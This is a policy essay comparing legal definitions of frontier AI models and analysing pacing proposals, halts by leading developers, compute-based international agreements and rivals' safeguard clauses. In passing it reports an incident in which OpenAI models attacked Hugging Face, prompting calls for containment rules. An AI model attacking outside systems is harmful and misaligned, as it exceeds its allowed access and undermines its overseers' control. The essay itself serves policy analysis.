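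*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the research group LawAI, points out that crossing the EU's compute line is enough to bring a model into the category but isn't necessary. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, after considering such things as its size, test results and number of users. SB 53, by contrast, doesn't cover a model below its line, whatever the model can do.

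A developer can try to rebut the presumption as follows:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will cross it.
2. With the notification, it may submit evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission decides whether the evidence is good enough. If it isn't, the model stays in the category.

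A developer whose model the Commission has designated can instead ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the run goes badly and the model is worse at everything than models anyone can download. The company could submit its test results and ask the Commission to exempt the model. This is a sensible way to correct errors from a compute threshold, since the developer has the evidence and must produce it.

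The procedure could also exempt a dangerous model. Suppose that in 2028 a follower uses the same amount of compute to build a model that can guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, but the leaders are far ahead by then. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced models. The follower could argue that its model no longer matches those models, so any risk it poses can't be systemic. The Commission could reply that "the most advanced" refers to a fixed level, or that the model's impact justifies designation on its own. Heim and Koessler read the phrase as a moving standard, which would favour the follower.

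The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have at least three months to object. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but reflecting the state of the art could mean raising it, so the Commission could use the Act to justify moving it either way.

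The EU also counts more of the compute behind a model than California does. Its total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, which would cover some distillation. This usually adds little, since producing a trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the EU's threshold. The EU does not count the much larger amount of compute used to train the model that generated the data.

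### The federal drafts and Anthropic's proposal

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained two definitions. The first covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as substantially helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that could easily be modified to do so. It applied even to models with safeguards. The second was a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This threshold determined who had to report to the government, pending a replacement from the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

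Congress has not replaced it. By December 4, 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed to add requirements for containing models after the Hugging Face hack, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.
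- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow.

The definition matters more in these proposals than in SB 53. If a transparency law covers a harmless model, the developer has to publish some extra documents, whereas a law like the MONITOR Act would block the model's release until the government agrees. A definition that misses a dangerous model also matters more, because the government would lose its chance to stop the release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. With a lag of four to seven months, followers could reach today's leading hacking abilities long before then.

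Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with exemptions for developers below certain levels of revenue and research spending. That threshold would probably cover most of the Claude models that a threshold of 10^26 misses.

If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, the lower threshold covers companies that trail the frontier for only about 15 months longer than the higher one. Even within that time, the exemptions could excuse a small company.

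### Four test cases

Comparing the definitions is easier with four invented models:

- **The leader.** In 2026 a large company uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that can guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen.
- **The follower.** In 2028 a small company reaches exactly the same level. At a sixfold yearly saving, it needs about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.
- **The harmless giant.** A large company spends 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a training run that fails, and the model is worse than free ones.
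- **The old model.** The leader's 2026 model is still on sale in 2030, when much stronger models exist.

A definition meant to find danger should cover every case except the harmless giant.

| Definition | Leader | Follower | Harmless giant | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act** | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered unless legislators raise the line |
| **The EU's comparison with the most advanced models, taken alone** | Covered | Missed | Not covered | Missed |
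| **The EU AI Act as a whole** | Covered | Missed unless the Commission designates it | Covered unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Covered unless the Commission raises the line or reclassifies it |
| **Anthropic's proposal** | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered unless Congress raises the line |
| **Biden's danger-based definition** | Covered | Covered if it has tens of billions of parameters | Not covered | Covered |

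Biden's danger-based definition comes closest to the right answers, but the government never used it to decide who had to report. Its minimum size would also have excluded a small distilled model. The relative standard does worst on a dangerous model that others have overtaken. The fixed compute lines still cover that older model, but only because it used a lot of compute in 2026. If it had needed only 9 × 10^25 FLOP, as some of Anthropic's best models might have, SB 53 would never have covered it.

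Which thresholds the follower crosses also depends on when it catches up. If it had caught up in 2027, it would have needed about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the thresholds in the EU and in Anthropic's proposal but below those in California and New York.

### How many models will cross 10^26

Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The count would almost double every year, so critics such as Michelle Lopes Maldonado expect a fixed threshold to cover far more models than lawmakers intended.

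Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the projection may be too high. Such counts depend on public estimates of training compute, which were typically too high for Claude. If the true number of models were always half the projection, there would be about 15 in 2027 and 100 in 2030. At the projected rate of growth, the category would reach any given size about 13 months later. It would still become large unless developers stopped increasing the compute they put into each model, which Kaplan thinks even a frontier developer might do.

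A count of models also overstates the number of companies with duties. Two hundred models could come from 20 companies that each released ten, and SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. The projection is therefore better evidence that regulators will need more staff than that small companies will face large costs. It is weak evidence of how many models will be dangerous.

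### Letting a regulator update the line

One remedy is to let an agency change the definition, since agencies can usually act faster than legislatures and know more about the technology. The LawAI paper describes a compromise in which a legislature writes a general definition and an agency supplies the technical details. The general definition still has to be right, because an agency can usually only fill in or interpret what the legislature wrote.

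California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change its compute threshold from 2027, but not its requirement that training cost more than $100 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at the prices used earlier. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, the same run costs less than $100 million after about one year. After four years, $100 million buys almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the bill would have covered only runs larger than that, even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold.

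The main objection to delegated updates is that an agency pursues the goal it is given, so one told to track the frontier may raise the line just as followers reach the dangerous level. Telling the agency to track the cheapest known dangerous model instead would avoid this. Companies can also challenge an American agency's definition in court more easily than a statute. Federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and they expect Congress to authorise major decisions clearly. A legislature that wants the line to move should therefore specify who may move it, in which direction and on what evidence.

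### Capability as a trigger

Another remedy is to define the category by what models can do. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered every model above 10^26 FLOP, plus any model whose developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Because that capability level was fixed, the bill would have covered the follower in 2028 if its general abilities matched, however little compute it used. Legislators later replaced the capability test with the $100 million minimum. According to the LawAI paper, this changed the definition's purpose from not missing dangerous models to not burdening cheap ones. Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

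The objection to a capability test is that developers can't measure a model's capability before training it, so they can't be sure whether the law will cover it. SB 1047's test would have required them to compare a planned model with one trained on more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, but no model was known to have crossed that threshold until Grok 3 in 2025. The test also measured general performance instead of dangerous skills.

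A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by writing a law that names a known dangerous model and a published set of tests for comparing new models with it on each dangerous skill. Developers would know the threshold in advance, but not whether a training run would reach it.

### Rules for companies instead of models

A law can also regulate the developer. A California ballot measure described by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) would have created a commission to oversee "frontier AI companies", defined as those that did substantial AI research and development in the state and met certain tests of scale. Under such a rule, the duties can apply to everything a qualifying company builds, whether a model used 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and even if it is still in testing. A rule of this kind could have covered both the Claude models below SB 53's line and the OpenAI models that attacked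 Hugging Face, if it also required companies to report such incidents.

A company-level rule would also cover large but harmless models, but that may cost little, since the company already has the staff and procedures. Companies would know whether the law applied to them before they began training. They would have less reason to keep a particular model just under a compute threshold, although they might move research into separate firms. SB 53's revenue test already addresses this by combining the revenue of companies under common control.

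The main objection is that company size is a poor guide to danger among followers. In 2028 the small company in the example has the same dangerous model as the 2026 leader but none of its revenue. Training DeepSeek's V3 would have cost under $6 million at $2 per chip-hour, although the company spent more on the research behind it. A company that publishes its model's parameters may also earn little from them while thousands of people use the model.

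Combining the tests covers more dangerous models only if meeting either test is enough. Suppose there are 100 dangerous models, of which 60 are above a compute line, 50 come from large companies and 40 meet both descriptions. A law that requires both covers 40 models, while one that requires either covers 70 and misses 30. SB 53's heavier duties and Anthropic's proposal require both, which keeps costs down for small companies but leaves out more followers. Adding a capability test as a third alternative could bring in many of the remaining 30, but only if someone had tested them.

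## What restraint by leaders achieves when others continue

Most laws so far require leading developers to test, disclose and report. In 2026 many of those developers' employees asked for something stronger, a way to slow the leaders down, which they called pacing. Slowing the leaders postpones the first dangerous model but doesn't stop followers from reaching the same level. If the leaders stop completely, a follower gets there first. The time gained depends on how far behind the followers are and how much of their progress comes from copying the leaders.

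### Whom the pacing proposals would bind

In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. By July 28 the letter had 1,134 signatories from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the count later passed 1,300, according to the think tank IFP. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, arguing that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

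Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, followed it in September with a three-step plan, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he asked Washington for a waiver because the second step could break competition law. Amodei thought even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make models behave as intended.

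In November Amodei turned the plan into principles for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. States could still pass stricter laws, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). But Amodei rejected stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

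Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that this is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. It estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI as good as the top human AI researchers by about two months.

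The AI Futures Project had published its own plan in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, list four rules that the government could impose on American companies:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally;
- minimum shares of computing, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes, which would leave 5% for making models more capable;
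- a ban on using any model for AI research until about nine months after its training ends;
- a cap on the risk each company creates, which outside assessors would estimate.

They would start with the simplest and work towards the risk cap, using either the second rule or the third on the way.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how to check a rule limiting the share of computing that companies use for research that makes models more capable. Each company would log its chip-hours, separate those used for this research from the rest, and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify it. In their example, pacing reduces the share for capability research from 66% to 20%. An appendix explains how to limit pacing to frontier companies.

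| Proposal | Binds now | Would bind if adopted |
|---|---|---|
| **The employees' letter** | Nobody | Whoever joined a later agreement |
| **Amodei's September plan** | Anthropic, which has admitted evaluators | Frontier companies in democracies, then other countries by agreement |
| **Amodei's November principles** | Anthropic, through its own waiting period and delay | Frontier companies in the United States |
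| **The AI Futures Project's plan** | Nobody | American companies that develop frontier models |
| **Dean and Larsen's audits** | Nobody | AI companies in general, or frontier companies only |

In Dean and Larsen's example, the leader spends 20% of its computing on capability research and an unregulated company spends 66%, so the unregulated company does more of this research once it has about 30% as much computing as the leader (0.20 / 0.66). A frontier-only rule would need to cover companies of that size, or it could let less regulated companies replace the leaders.

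China's best companies may be close to that point. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. If the Chinese company kept using two-thirds of its computing power for capability research while the American company cut its share to 20%, the two would use almost equal amounts of computing power for it.

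### A leader that halts and a follower that continues

Suppose that a model at a danger threshold takes 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. The leader can afford 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a follower 5 × 10^25. Better methods reduce the compute needed sixfold a year, and each developer's compute doubles. The lag formula used earlier gives the time until each developer crosses:

leader: ln(10^27 / (5 × 10^26)) / ln(6 × 2) = ln 2 / ln 12 = 0.28 years

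follower: ln(10^27 / (5 × 10^25)) / ln(6 × 2) = ln 20 / ln 12 = 1.2 years

If the leader halts now, it never crosses the threshold, and the follower is the first to do so. The halt may also slow the follower, for example to a threefold yearly improvement in methods and 1.5-fold yearly growth in compute. The follower would then reach the threshold in ln 20 / ln 4.5, or 2.0 years.

| | Leader crosses | Follower crosses | Delay to the first crossing |
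|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody halts** | 0.28 years | 1.2 years | None |
| **Leader halts, follower keeps its pace** | Never | 1.2 years | 11 months |
| **Leader halts, follower slows** | Never | 2.0 years | About 21 months |

In the middle row, the follower crosses on the same day as it would have without the halt. If the main worry is that terrorists will misuse the follower's model, the halt gains no time. It also removes the 11 months in which only the leader would have had the capability, when testers could have studied it and defenders could have used it, as they used Mythos Preview. The halt does gain 11 months if the main worry is that the leader will lose control of its own model, because no model at that level exists during that time.

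The leader could also pause for 11 months, then resume and still cross the threshold just before an unaffected follower, assuming its methods and compute stood still during the pause. If the follower slowed, the pause could last almost 21 months. Alternatively, the leader could keep working but limit the growth of its compute, adjusted for better methods, to 1.8-fold a year instead of twelvefold. Either option delays the first crossing but uses up most of the leader's head start.

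A paused company might keep buying chips, so it could resume with far more computing power than it had when it stopped. Lifland and colleagues warn that chips left idle under a long international agreement could cause very fast progress if the agreement collapsed.

The example assumes that the halt covers models the leader uses only internally, that nobody steals or distills its models, and that there is one follower with the staff and the will to continue. It also assumes that any slowdown starts at once. The result depends strongly on how fast methods improve. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 1 to 50 for this rate. A follower that the halt doesn't slow, and whose compute doubles yearly, would cross the threshold after 4.3 years at the low end of that range and after eight months at the high end.

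### How much a halt would slow followers

The bottom row of the table depends on the claim that followers advance more slowly when the leader stops. Lifland and colleagues argue that a halt by American companies would leave Chinese companies with less capable American models to distill and worse models and methods to steal. They estimate that America leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

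Together, those two estimates imply that Chinese developers would advance at between a third and two-thirds of their present speed. In the worked example, the slower follower advances at about 60% of its previous speed, so the example assumes a slowdown near the mild end of that range.

A leader's halt could delay followers that rely on distillation. Suppose that copying the leader's answers cuts the compute a follower needs to a third. If the leader crosses the threshold and offers its model to customers, the follower can distill the dangerous capability and cross after nine months. If the leader halts below the threshold, the follower can copy only up to the level where the leader stopped and must do the rest itself. It then crosses after about 14 months, assuming that the copied skills give it no further head start. The halt delays this follower by about five months.

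A leader gains less from a halt if it can prevent distillation another way. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers could do with their own chips, data and researchers from what they obtain from the United States. The second category includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, and help from American models. A halt reduces only some of these. For example, it does not stop smuggling, and Chinese researchers could keep using existing American models to write code. tilmanr and Schaeffer want distillation to get more attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to fix.

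The effect of a halt also depends on when it begins, because followers can still copy anything the leader released beforehand. If the leader has already crossed a threshold, stopping its next model does nothing to keep followers from crossing the same one. GLM-5.3 has already roughly matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability, so a pause in December 2026 could affect only higher thresholds.

The risk of theft may be a stronger reason for restraint than distillation, because a thief gets the whole model at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal most of it overnight, and argues that pacing would give companies time to protect their models. Amodei said one of the main reasons for the six-week delay was to better protect the model's parameters. If a company trains a dangerous model before it can keep thieves out, it may shorten the lag to almost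 nothing.

### Why followers still arrive

Even if a halt slows followers greatly, they will eventually reach the threshold as long as their compute or methods keep improving. The newsletter essay *America First* points out that the supposed need for global coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States. Overtaking matters for military and economic competition, but a follower can cross a fixed danger threshold without overtaking anyone.

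Parrack thinks that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. It could run more experiments, so it could match China's research speed with a fraction of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. It could also run more AI systems for defence. Pacing may not slow it down much, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. These are good reasons to expect the United States to stay ahead while pacing, but Chinese developers could still reach a dangerous level.

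The AI Futures Project accepts this limit. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and therefore probably requires an agreement with China. The project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks fail and China is determined to keep going, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

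The value of a halt depends on what people do during it. If nobody uses the time for defences, safety research or negotiation, the world faces the same dangerous model 11 or 21 months later, and a developer that did not join the halt has it first. IFP recommends using the existing talks between the US and China to prepare ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

### Limits that cover everyone

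An international agreement could bind followers directly. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how governments might lose the ability to bind them this way. The agreement would prohibit training above a compute limit, move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track every new chip. States would check that their rivals were complying.

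Better training methods weaken such an agreement in two ways. Once developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the limit allows, governments have to lower the limit. And as the compute needed keeps falling, it becomes possible to train one on a small group of chips that nobody monitors. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

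Suppose again that a dangerous model needs 10^27 FLOP today, and that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. A hundred chips running for a year provide about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of what the model needs. The next table shows how long it takes before a year of training on a hidden cluster is enough.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 100 hidden chips | 10 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
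| **Threefold** | 6.1 years | 8.2 years |
| **Sixfold** | 3.7 years | 5.0 years |
| **Sixtyfold** | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |

At the sixfold rate, lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters from 100 chips to 10 gains about 15 months. But inspectors then have to find clusters a tenth of the size, which is harder and more intrusive. The table may be too pessimistic, because many improvements in training help less at small scale. But it also leaves out improvements in chips, and developers might learn to train one model across many separate clusters, so that ten hidden clusters of 10 chips could match one cluster of 100. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between them. If a single consumer chip became enough to reach the danger threshold, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

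Barnett therefore thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. If restrictions kept the yearly improvement to 1.5-fold, the hundred hidden chips would need about 16 years instead of 3.7. The restrictions would be hard to enforce because researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may not open secret laboratories to inspectors. Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve much less once AI could do the research itself.

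Controlling large training runs is still easier than containing a dangerous model after someone has trained it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a single cluster with only a few chips can run it. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no known method lets one government prove to another that it has deleted every copy. An agreement reached before any model crosses the danger threshold could concentrate on large training runs, but a later one would have to control the use of small clusters everywhere.

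Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that governments have less time than they thought. At the speeds above, 8,000 chips could do that much computation in a year. backslashN considers this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, including the AI Futures Project's international plan, which would publish advances in methods, assuming that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, even with the better methods of 2026. That is about 80 times what a hundred chips can do in a year, so small hidden clusters would not be enough yet.

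### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Leaders can also respond to a careless follower by relaxing their own safeguards. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause for cases where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that capability if it:

- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened;
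- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announces the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, which also covered a rival that was about to cross a threshold. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards in that case because it would add little to the existing risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic has since replaced that edition, most recently with version 3.4, so the 2025 wording may not match what its policy now permits.

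Both clauses are based on marginal risk. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards burden the careful company's customers and protect few people. The strength of this argument depends on how easily attackers can switch models. Suppose five careful companies each stop 99% of attackers, a careless follower stops only 50%, and 100 attackers try each of the six models every year. The table shows how many succeed if blocked attackers give up, and how many succeed if they all try the follower's model next.

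| Safeguards at the five careful companies | Blocked attackers give up | Blocked attackers switch |
|---|---|---|
| **All stop 99%** | 55 | 303 |
| **One stops 90%, four stop 99%** | 64 | 307 |
| **All stop 90%** | 100 | 325 |

When attackers switch freely, one company's decision to use weaker safeguards raises the number of successes from 303 to about 307, which the company could reasonably call a small change. When attackers give up instead of switching, the same decision raises the number from 55 to 64, and if all five companies use weaker safeguards, the number almost doubles.

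OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than its rival sets a minimum, but the least careful developer determines that minimum. In this example, a company could weaken its safeguards until they stopped 51%, then 21% if the next follower stopped only 20%. If the follower's model is open-weight, users can remove its protections, so almost any safeguard would be stronger. This could already matter for hacking, since GLM-5.3 is available to download.

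One company lowering its safeguards could also lead others to lower theirs. Suppose a follower crosses a threshold without safeguards, and company A lowers its own in response. Company B can now point to two weakly protected models, and company C to three. Each reduction looks smaller beside the risk that the earlier ones created. Anthropic's 2025 wording also counted rivals that were about to cross a threshold, so companies could lower their standards in anticipation of each other. Koessler and colleagues saw the same danger in counting expected releases.

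A halt by the leaders could start this process. In the worked example, a follower that never agreed to any restraint is the first to cross the threshold, after 14 months. If its model has weak safeguards, a leader with such a clause may resume development and release an equally dangerous model with less protection than it would have used before the halt.

A company could guard against this by judging each proposed change as if every rival would copy it. In the table's first column, it would count 45 extra successful attackers instead of nine. It could also keep comparing total risk with the level before the first company lowered its safeguards, and restore its own safeguards if the follower improved. Outside evaluators like those Amodei wants inside the companies could check the calculation, since a company that could gain customers by weakening its safeguards should not be the only judge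 of whether they are safe.
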